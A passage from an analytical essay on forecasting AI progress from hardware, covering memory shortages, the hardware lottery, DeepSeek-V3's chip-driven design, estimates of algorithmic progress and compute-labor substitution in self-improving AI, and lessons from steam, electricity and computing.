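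New factories could relieve the shortages more fully, but they take years. TSMC does not expect its converted plant in Japan to start production until 2027, and SemiAnalysis thinks the company will need at least two years to catch up with demand. Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* cites analysts who expect HBM supply to be about 40% short of demand at the end of 2027. According to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*, SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, and a new plant on which it is spending $13 billion will not open before then.

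Companies can reallocate existing capacity within months in response to prices, but adding capacity takes two to four years. This delay makes shortages useful for forecasting a year or two ahead, because production in 2027 depends mostly on factories that companies have already built or started. It also makes longer forecasts riskier, because memory makers are planning plants for 2030 based on demand in 2026. If AI spending falls before then, those plants could produce a glut.

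## How hardware favours some AI methods, and what algorithms add on their own

Shortages influence the hardware that companies build. That hardware may in turn influence which methods researchers pursue, because a method that runs badly on the available chips is expensive to test and easy to dismiss. If so, knowing which chips are coming might let us predict which kinds of AI method will succeed. But better algorithms also drive progress, and AI systems now help find them, so progress could come to depend less on hardware.

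### The hardware lottery and the bitter lesson

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) introduced that term for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is the long delay between the neural-network methods of the 1980s and AlexNet. She attributes much of the delay to CPUs, which were badly suited to multiplying large matrices. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Software was also an obstacle, because until the mid-1990s most AI researchers used LISP and Prolog, which suited systems based on logical rules but made neural networks awkward to program.

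In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) draws a different lesson from the same history. He argues that general methods that can use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if computing power were fixed, so they build their own knowledge into their programs, which helps for a few years. Sutton recalls that chess researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game were dismayed when deep search on special hardware beat Kasparov.

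Sutton's rule suggests choosing methods that keep improving as compute grows. Hooker adds that the method must be able to use the chips that companies actually make. Both ideas are hard to test, because it is easier to recognize a method that uses computation well after it has won. Sutton's rule also does not help to choose between two methods that both scale. The chess example is less clear than it looks. Search won, but there is evidence that a modern program could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 computer, which suggests that better search could have won with much less hardware.

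### Why GPUs suit transformers better than recurrent networks

The LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes text one token at a time. At each step it combines the new token with a summary of the earlier ones, so it cannot start on token 500 until it has finished token 499. During training, a transformer processes all the tokens in a passage at once.

The roofline rule gives a rough idea of what this costs. Suppose that each network has a layer with 100 million weights and trains on 32 passages of 1,000 tokens. Making the predictions takes 2 × 100 million × 32,000, or 6.4 trillion, operations in both networks. But the transformer can read the weights from memory once for all the tokens, while the recurrent network has to read them 1,000 times, once per step. With Nvidia's published speeds for two of its chips, the times are:

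| Layer and chip | Arithmetic | Reading weights | Arithmetic speed used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, H100 (2022) | 6.5 ms | 0.06 ms | 100% |
| Recurrent, H100 (2022) | 6.5 ms | 60 ms | 11% |
| Recurrent, P100 (2016) | 604 ms | 546 ms | 100% |

(The P100 row uses four bytes per weight and the H100 rows use two, as was usual for each chip.)

On the P100, the chip used for the first transformers, the recurrent layer could in theory have kept the arithmetic circuits busy. On the H100, it leaves them idle most of the time, because arithmetic speed increased much more than memory bandwidth from the P100 to the H100. Anyone who knew about the memory wall in 2017 had good reason to expect step-by-step training to become less competitive.

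The idealized calculation leaves out attention and the short delay before each step, which would slow the recurrent network further. Engineers can keep a small network's weights in fast memory on the chip, or train on about 300 passages at once, which would keep the H100 busy.

The transformer also has an advantage over the LSTM that does not depend on hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the two by the number of operations they need, not by running time, and finds that the transformer needs far fewer. It would probably have replaced the LSTM even on chips that ran both equally well.

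Recurrent networks also have an advantage when generating text. The transformer must then work one token at a time too, and its KV cache keeps growing, while a recurrent network's summary stays the same size. This has revived interest in related designs such as Mamba-2 (2024), which rearranges the recurrent calculation so that GPUs can do it with large matrix multiplications during training. Hardware trends therefore favour methods that train in parallel, including some recurrent designs as well as the transformer.

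### Designing a model around restricted chips

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek adapted a model to its Nvidia H800 chips. To comply with export rules, Nvidia had cut the speed of the chips' NVLink connections from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, counting both directions.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts in a typical layer over eight servers, and each token goes to eight of those experts. In practice, the links inside a server carried about 160 gigabytes a second in each direction, and each link between servers carried about 40. To reduce traffic on the slower links, DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the slower network once per server, and the fast links inside then pass it to the GPUs that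 hold its experts.

This rule halves the slow traffic in the worst case. If the model chose experts at random, a token would need about 5.3 servers on average, so the typical saving is closer to a quarter. The rule also limits which experts the model can combine, for reasons unrelated to language.

DeepSeek also avoided splitting individual layers across GPUs during training, because that requires the fastest links. It trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, after tests on two smaller models showed a relative loss of accuracy below 0.25%.

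The same model could run much faster on different hardware. Zhao and colleagues calculate that communication between servers limits V3 to 67 tokens a second for each user, while the links in a GB200 NVL72 rack would allow about 1,200. Nobody had tested the higher figure, which holds only if computation takes no longer than communication.

These choices are good evidence that hardware shapes the details of a model, but weaker evidence that it determines the general method. DeepSeek's previous model already used mixture-of-experts and a compressed KV cache, and Google and Meta have built mixture-of-experts models without such restrictions on their chips.

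### Good ideas without suitable hardware

DeepSeek also tested a number format called LogFMT, which stores the logarithms of values to spread the available numbers more evenly across the data. In tests on models with about 7 billion weights, the 8-bit version was more accurate than two standard 8-bit formats, and a 10-bit version did about as well as a standard 16-bit format. But the H800's matrix units cannot multiply numbers in LogFMT, and the chip is slow at computing the logarithms needed to convert them. DeepSeek dropped the idea because conversion could have made communication take 50% to 100% longer.

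This is unusually clear evidence of a hardware lottery because DeepSeek measured accuracy separately from speed. The idea worked but ran too slowly on the chip. It was only a minor improvement, and we rarely have such clear evidence for larger ideas.

Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a 2017 design for recognizing images. Its inventors wanted networks to handle rotated objects better by representing how an object's parts fit together. Capsule networks run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, which are optimized for matrix multiplication. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have beaten their rivals on better-suited chips.

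*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that a lack of efficient hardware may also hold back text diffusion, which refines many words of a passage together over several rounds. This example is less convincing, because working on many words at once lets a GPU do more arithmetic each time it reads a weight.

Chip designers have good reasons to favor established methods. In 2020 Hooker reported that a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million, took two to three years to develop, and was worth making only if customers would need it for more than three years. Designers could therefore safely invest in units for matrix multiplication but not in units for capsule networks.

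Researchers can also influence chip design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write software for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, which would also help create a market for it. Zhao and colleagues published a list of requests to chipmakers that includes built-in support for the way they scale blocks of 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips already had something similar. Chipmakers' plans therefore partly reflect the methods researchers already use, so a forecaster who relies on those plans may learn more about current methods than about new ones.

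### How fast algorithms improve

Most estimates suggest that algorithms have improved faster than chips, which limits how much hardware can explain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay from February 2026, collect several estimates of how many times less compute a model needs each year for the same performance:

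| Basis of the estimate | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Performance of hundreds of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.5–3× |
| Training to the level of GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5× |
| Falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware | 3× |
| All stages of development, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3.5× |
| A guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025) | 4× |
| All stages of development, Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) | 10× |

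The agreement around threefold is weaker evidence than it appears because the underlying estimates are uncertain. The first credits algorithms with any performance improvement that extra compute alone doesn't explain, so it also counts better training data and errors in the compute figures as algorithmic progress. Few companies have disclosed their training compute since 2024, so errors in those figures have probably grown. In price-based estimates, a cut in profit margins can look like a technical improvement. Ho's figure also has a very wide range.

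Even so, we can use the estimates to compare algorithms with hardware. If algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows fivefold, models improve as though compute alone had grown 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 41% of that growth, better chip price-performance for 15%, and higher spending and longer training for the rest. With Ho's tenfold estimate, algorithms account for 59% and chips for 10%.

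This division assumes that the same algorithms would have helped just as much if compute had not grown, which is probably wrong.

### Gains that need a large computer

Ho and others estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to reconstruct that total gain from individual inventions.

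They first took a small transformer, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Because the gains overlapped, a modern transformer measured 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens raised the total gain to about 76 times, still far below 22,000.

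Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and found the growing advantage over the LSTM that Ho reports. Their projections to larger scales imply roughly this relationship:

advantage over the LSTM ∝ compute^0.35

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.2. But the advantage of a modern transformer over one without the main improvements made since 2017 hardly changed with scale, and neither did the advantage of Adam over an older training procedure.

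Extended to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, these results give a total gain of about 3,360 times:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Balancing model size and data as Chinchilla did | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes whose benefit does not grow with scale | 2.6× | 12% |

A researcher limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP, a fiftieth of AlexNet's compute, would have got only about a 20-fold gain from the decade's improvements in algorithms, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years.

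Measured yearly rates of algorithmic progress can also partly reflect growth in compute. As compute grows, a mixture-of-experts transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM increases by 63% a year even if nobody invents anything, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two.

The main weakness is how far the trend is extrapolated. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights. If it was trained at the Chinchilla ratio, the 2023 figure requires extending the trend to about 100,000 times the compute used to train it. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. Two older studies found that changing a model's design made little difference to how its performance scaled.

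Independent estimates at intermediate scale provide some support. For 2017, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a 77-fold advantage, while Ho and others had estimated 60-fold, and Sanderson and colleagues had estimated 20- to 50-fold at about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The two changes that depend on scale still accounted for most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues altered the gap between the two designs' scaling slopes by 25%. But their experiments do not cover training data, and their analysis stops in 2023, before reasoning models. According to one estimate, those models brought an improvement equivalent to ten times more pretraining compute.

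If most large algorithmic gains depend on scale, a halt in hardware growth would also slow algorithmic progress. A laboratory with small computers might reject a method that performs worse at small scale but would perform better at a larger one.

### Can research labor replace compute?

AI could soon increase the supply of research labor much faster than factories can increase the supply of chips. In one early sign of this, contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex added very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. In October 2026, however, Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research.

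Even unlimited labor would not help much if every new idea needed a large experiment. Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to labor when labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and careful thinking can replace many experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the whole project.

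The usual formula for research effort F, with compute K, labor L and elasticity σ, is:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight given to compute. (At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).) If γ is one half and compute stays fixed, extra labor has these effects:

| Increase in labor | Research effort if σ = 2 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.3× | 3.2× | 1.8× |
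| 100× | 30× | 10× | 1.98× |
| 1,000,000× | 250,000× | 1,000× | 2× |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a million times as many researchers would only double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show why this matters for self-improving AI. In their model, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of algorithms and F is research effort, which combines labor and compute. φ measures how past progress affects the search for new ideas, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more AI researchers. If labor and compute are substitutes, growth can become explosive when φ + λ is above 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If they are complements, φ alone must be above 1. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers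 could then have caused an explosion without help from AI.

### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute from the wages, staff numbers and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured compute in ordinary units, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. When they instead measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of the largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without extra experiments.

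Suppose, for example, that wages and staff numbers stay the same while compute becomes ten times cheaper, and that the company's largest model and its research compute both grow 100-fold. Measured in ordinary units, compute per researcher has risen 100-fold while labor has become ten times more expensive relative to compute, so the elasticity is log 100 ÷ log 10, or 2. But a full-scale experiment now costs ten times more, and the company still runs the same number per researcher, so measuring compute in full-scale experiments gives an elasticity of 0.

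The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that small experiments are enough for many minor improvements, but not for the most important improvement, the transformer. This is a reason to take the second estimate seriously.

The data for that estimate are poor, though. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and their staff numbers include people who do no research. They assumed every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of full-scale experiments a company can run never changes, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. Epoch AI instead estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work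 outside the final training runs.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the need to know the elasticity by asking instead whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. Two of them work at METR, an organization that tests AI systems and says it studies this question to improve its forecasts of what AI will be able to do (METR, 2026).

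They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Suppose that a one-point gain on the index raises research effort by a fraction x. From past growth rates, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this eventually raises the efficiency of algorithms by about the same fraction, and that this in turn adds about 6.5x points to the index. Progress accelerates if each point leads to more than one further point:

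6.5x > 1, or x > 0.15

So each point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear how much AI helped engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains and labor is only one part of research. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones.

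The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that algorithms and research effort both grow threefold a year. If algorithms improve only twofold, the same formula gives a threshold of 24%. If they improve tenfold, as Ho estimates, the threshold is about 7%, and the rough figure of 9% would exceed it, which would reverse the conclusion.

Limited compute could stop the acceleration even if it began. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate gains that depend on scale with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by either T or the quality of algorithms (A), whichever is smaller. If T stays at 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Further improvements in A then have no effect until the company gets more compute.

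They also point out that researchers may have developed methods for large computers because they expected to have them. If compute stopped growing, people and AI systems would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs. This could keep progress going for a while, but past data cannot show how long, because compute has not stayed fixed for a long period since deep learning took off.

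A small experiment gives some evidence of diminishing returns. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns declined more slowly. The result for agents comes from a single run on one task, and newer models may do better.

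*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI can replace human research labor but deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Its conditions for acceleration are therefore incomplete as a forecast.

### Which predictions about methods hold up

The best-supported prediction is that leading methods will continue to train in parallel and rely on large matrix multiplications. This should hold for at least the few years that current chips remain in use, because a method without these features would waste most of the chips' arithmetic speed. A much better algorithm could still overcome this disadvantage.

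In 2020, Hooker predicted more specifically that the next few generations of chips would support two ways of compressing neural networks that ran badly at the time: removing individual weights that contributed little, and storing different weights with different precision. Chipmakers did move in this direction, but not exactly as researchers had wanted. Nvidia's chips can skip zeros only when they follow a regular pattern, and Blackwell scales low-precision numbers in blocks.

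Designers will probably also reduce traffic over the slowest link, as DeepSeek did when it limited each token to four servers. That limit should become less useful as more developers train on racks that connect 72 GPUs at high speed. If developers with such racks keep using it, hardware was probably not the main reason for it.

Hardware trends are much less useful for predicting which of two methods will win when both suit the same chips. In May 2017, a month before the transformer appeared, researchers at Facebook published a translation system built from convolutional networks, which GPUs can also train in parallel. Chip trends were a good reason to expect both designs to replace recurrent networks, but not to expect the transformer to beat the convolutional design.

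## Comparisons with steam, electricity and the computer

We can use the history of steam power, electricity and the computer to check how much people could have predicted from hardware trends, because it covers decades and we know the outcomes. Someone who followed engines, motors or chips could have forecast costs reasonably well, but it was much harder to forecast when the economy would benefit and from which uses.

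### How a core technology and its uses improve each other

Economists call steam, electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies. The standard theory comes from *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; journal version 1995), which defines a general-purpose technology as one that many industries use, that has a lot of room to improve, and that makes research in those industries more productive as it improves. A faster chip, for example, makes it worth writing software that would have been too slow before. The software attracts buyers, and their money gives the chipmaker a reason to design an even faster chip.

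This loop can run slowly because each side considers only its own profit. Suppose a better chip would cost $100 million to develop and would then add $80 million to the chipmaker's profits and $50 million to its customers'. Together they would gain $30 million, but the chipmaker would lose $20 million. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that if the two sides only buy and sell at arm's length, both will innovate too little and too late. Both can slow down further if they have difficulty forecasting each other's progress. Closer arrangements, such as AI companies' offers to pay for new memory production lines, help.

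In this theory, progress in the core technology should lead its users to invent more, but the theory doesn't specify what they will invent or when. The theory applies to AI twice, because chips are a core technology that AI uses, and AI may itself be a core technology for other industries. The historical evidence is mostly about productivity across the economy, so it is more useful for predicting when AI will affect other industries than when AI models will improve.

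### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but he could not get a large cylinder made accurately enough to keep steam from leaking past the piston. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a machine for boring cannon, and he soon adapted the method to engine cylinders. Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, reported that a 50-inch cylinder was accurate to about the thickness of an old shilling. The first commercial engines started work in 1776. The arms trade had paid for the boring machine Watt needed, much as video-game players later paid for GPUs. Someone who knew Watt's design and heard about Wilkinson's machine could have predicted a working engine within a year or two.

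The effect on the economy took far longer. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to growth in British output per worker. There were two sources of gain: businesses installed more steam power per worker, and each unit of power became cheaper. To measure the gain from cheaper power, Crafts multiplied the fall in the annual cost of one horsepower by the number of horsepower in use. Between 1870 and 1910 the cost fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in 1900 prices, and Britain's stationary engines supplied 9.66 million horsepower by the end of the period:

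£3.9 × 9.66 million ≈ £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP

That averages about 0.05% a year over 40 years. The totals below also include newly installed engines and the railways. The costs are for a textile mill and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Annual cost of one horsepower at the end | Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | £20.4 | 0.01% a year |
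| 1800–1830 | £20.4 | 0.02% |
| 1830–1850 | £13.4 | 0.20% |
| 1850–1870 | £8.0 | 0.38% |
| 1870–1910 | £4.0 | 0.21% |

An earlier version of Crafts's paper puts the delay between Watt's engine and steam's largest effect at about 80 years. The published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), puts it at about 100. Both estimates are reasonable, because steam's effect was largest from 81 to 101 years after Watt's patent.

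Watt's engines used low-pressure steam and burned about 12.5 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. High-pressure engines eventually needed only 5 pounds, but they required stronger boilers, which were not economical for textile mills until the 1840s. Water power also remained cheap in many places. Steam did not match water's total horsepower in Britain until 1830, when steam engines made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital stock.

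An observer in 1800 could have extrapolated costs from the previous 40 years, during which one horsepower had fallen from £33.5 to £20.4 a year. She would have predicted £8.6 for 1870, close to the true figure of £8.0. But she would have predicted £14 for 1830, when the cost was still £20.4. (The good forecast for 1870 is partly luck, because the 1760 figure is for an older engine pumping out a mine.)

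She would also have struggled to name steam's most important use. Railways provided about two-thirds of steam's contribution between 1850 and 1870. They needed compact high-pressure engines, strong rails and enormous investment, and the cost of running a mill engine was little help in predicting any of those. The first major line opened in 1830, after three decades in which the cost of steam power in mills had hardly changed.

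### Electricity

Factories first used electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Most factories then had a single steam engine that turned long steel shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines below. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electric motors gradually replaced this arrangement. At first, owners swapped the steam engine for a large motor and kept the shafts. In the 1890s some began to use group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. Later they adopted unit drive, with a separate motor for every machine.

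Savings on power were a poor guide to the value of electric motors. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel accounted for only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so even the largest saving would have lowered total costs by about 0.75%. Unit drive had a larger benefit because managers no longer had to line machines up along a shaft. They could arrange them in the order of the work, install overhead cranes and expand a building without rebuilding the power system. According to a 1901 summary of manufacturers' reports, output often rose by 20% to 30% with the same space, machines and workers. Early adopters were probably not typical, but even a much smaller gain in output would have been worth more than the savings on coal.

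To benefit from unit drive, factories needed more than new motors. Each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as with group drive. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines, and factories needed cheap electricity from utilities, which became the main suppliers only in the 1910s. David and Wright (1999) point out in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that owners also had little reason to scrap factories that still worked.

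David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, notes how little had changed by 1899, when only 3% of American homes had electric light. Devine's figures for American factories show a further delay between installing motors and benefiting from them:

| Year | Share of machine power from electric motors | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 |
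| 1919 | 53% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

From 1909 to 1919, electric motors' share of factory power rose by 28 percentage points, but output per hour rose by only 12%. In the next decade, the share rose by 25 points and output per hour rose by 72%. Someone who tracked motor installations and assumed a constant benefit from each would not have predicted the faster growth in output per hour.

The surge had other causes too. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries in the 1920s, which suggests a common cause such as electrification. But mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. This gave employers a new reason to use labor efficiently, and the strong economy encouraged them to build new plants. Forecasting the surge would have required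 predicting a war and changes in immigration law, as well as better motors.

Some engineers correctly predicted the move to unit drive. By 1904 most observers expected it to take over for nearly all large tools, and the engineer G. S. Dunn thought even very small machines would soon have their own motors. They were too optimistic about the timing, since unit drive became the main method only after the First World War. Their evidence came largely from factories that had tried unit drive, and motor prices alone would not have shown them why it was valuable.

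### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The figures Crafts uses for American non-farm businesses show that computing (including software and telecommunications equipment) was already contributing to growth by then, although overall growth did not speed up much until after 1995.

| Period | Growth in output per hour | From using more computing equipment | From making that equipment more efficiently |
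|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1990 | 1.36% a year | 0.41 points | 0.27 points |
| 1991–1995 | 1.54% | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 1996–2001 | 2.43% | 1.02 | 0.77 |

Even in the first period, computing contributed 0.68 points a year, compared with steam's peak of 0.38. American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which may account for up to 0.2 points of computing's figure, but the remainder is still higher than steam's peak. Crafts, who had made a similar comparison in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), argues that the real puzzle is why economists expected so much so soon.

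One explanation for the delay before 1995 is that companies first had to reorganize their work and connect their computers. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that general-purpose technologies require large investments, such as training and new procedures, which official statistics often miss (reported in Wladawsky-Berger, 2019).

Suppose a company has 100 workers who make 100 units a week, and it assigns 10 of them to redesign its work around computers. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the 10 workers are creating something valuable. After the redesign, all 100 workers make units again, and output rises to 120. Measured productivity rises by a third, although the real improvement over the old system is 20%. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like a J.

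Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that counting such investments in computing would make the level of American productivity in 2017 about 16% higher than the official figure. They inferred the hidden investments from companies' stock-market values, so the estimate depends on investors having valued those investments roughly correctly. The theory is also hard to test early on, because a company that is successfully redesigning its work can show the same drop in productivity as one that is wasting money on computers.

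Progress in components would have been a more useful guide for computing than for steam or electricity. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that electricity spread more broadly than computing, but that the price of computing kept falling steeply. Making computing equipment more efficiently raised measured productivity directly, and accounted for over 40% of computing's contribution after 1995. The economist Dale Jorgenson linked part of the acceleration in growth to chip prices, which began falling faster around 1995. Someone tracking chips could have noticed the faster fall as it happened, but chips had already been improving rapidly for two decades without such an effect on growth.

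In his 1965 article on chips, Moore predicted that integrated circuits would lead to home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communication devices. This is probably the best example of someone predicting the direction of technology from its components, and Moore was an engineer who understood what smaller and cheaper circuits would allow. He did not say when these products would arrive, and we can learn little from one famous success about how many similar forecasts failed.

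### Will AI spread slowly or quickly?

The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) describes AI as probably a general-purpose technology and predicts that its full effects will take time, because earlier technologies required broad changes in how people worked. According to the article, steam brought workers into factories, electricity led to new production lines, and computers changed how companies handled administration.

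Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and the later adaptation of people and organizations. Methods can improve quickly while organizations adapt slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous or the law requires human oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in such fields to lag decades behind invention. Electrification supports their argument, because better motors did not remove the need to rebuild factories.

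AI may spread faster than earlier technologies because companies can deliver it over networks that already exist. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and wiring to use electricity, while an office worker today can open a chatbot on a computer she already has. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that almost 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. The comparable figures were about 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for personal computers after three. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that, in the same research, generative AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, so people who had tried it did not necessarily use it much.

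Demand in 2026 looks more like the fast case. GPU rental prices rose early in the year even though, by Epoch AI's estimates, the world's capacity to run AI agents was growing more than fourfold a year. If demand had grown more slowly than supply, prices would normally have fallen. But some of that demand comes from training and experiments, so total demand overstates how quickly other industries are adopting AI.

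Even if purchases of AI grow rapidly, productivity may not rise for a long time. In 1919, electric motors already drove more than half of American factory machinery, but most of the productivity gains were still to come. Where the gains from AI appear would be better evidence of whether electrification is a good guide. It is a good guide if the gains appear mainly in new companies or in departments that have reorganized around AI, but a poor one if companies become much more productive by adding AI to their existing procedures.

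AI could also speed up the reorganization, whereas electric motors could not redesign factories. A coding agent can rewrite some of the software that a company needs to change before it can use AI well. The agent has less influence over regulation, professional training and customers' trust, so the delay may shrink much more in some industries than in others.

Each view could therefore be right about different industries. Helpman and Trajtenberg's *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (1996) models a new technology that reaches one industry after another, each of which goes through its own slow period before growth picks up. The paper applies this model to the transistor, which makers of hearing aids adopted years before carmakers did. Programming, where automated tests can quickly check an AI system's work, may change long before medicine. National productivity would at first rise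 only slightly, because a small industry would gain a lot and the others almost nothing.

It is also uncertain how long any gains will last. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb as an example of an invention that raises productivity growth only while it spreads. Once nearly everyone has it, output per hour stays higher but growth returns to its earlier rate. A general-purpose technology such as the dynamo, which generates electricity, has a longer effect because it keeps prompting new inventions. A tool that improves research, such as the microscope, can also have a lasting effect. Rapid adoption of chatbots would be consistent with all three patterns, so adoption alone does not show how long the gains will last.

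Developers can train better AI models before most companies have learned to use the old ones, so slow adoption would not directly stop models from improving. It could still slow improvement indirectly, because AI companies need revenue and investment to buy more chips, and investors might lose patience if customers take decades to benefit.

### Hindsight and the small number of cases

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to form a useful category. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, discusses his 2011 criticisms. Field notes that a single-purpose invention like the cotton gin can have large effects, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses but little economic importance. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen does not qualify because it has many close substitutes.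 They accept that the category has a fuzzy boundary but still find it useful, much as economists find it useful to talk about monopolies.

Field also argues that the steam turbine, not the dynamo, was the critical invention for commercial electric power. Bekar and colleagues answer that electricity was an evolving group of technologies with no single critical invention. Anyone who forecasts by following components has to choose which ones. Experts still disagree about electricity a century later, so a forecaster in 1890 could easily have followed the wrong machine.

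General-purpose technologies are also hard to recognize early. Bekar and colleagues say that computers and the internet became general-purpose technologies unexpectedly. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right features but have not become efficient enough for wide use. People did recognize the potential of biotechnology early, so foresight is possible. But steam, electricity and computing are on the list of general-purpose technologies because they succeeded. David and Wright worry that economists now call so many technologies general-purpose that the term is losing its meaning.

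The theory adds little independent evidence that AI must follow the same path. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, productivity grows slowly or even falls while people invest in what a new technology needs, then rises. Bekar and colleagues point out that economists designed the early models to produce this pattern, and that later models do not require it. Lasers, which they count as a general-purpose technology, fitted into the existing economy without much upheaval.

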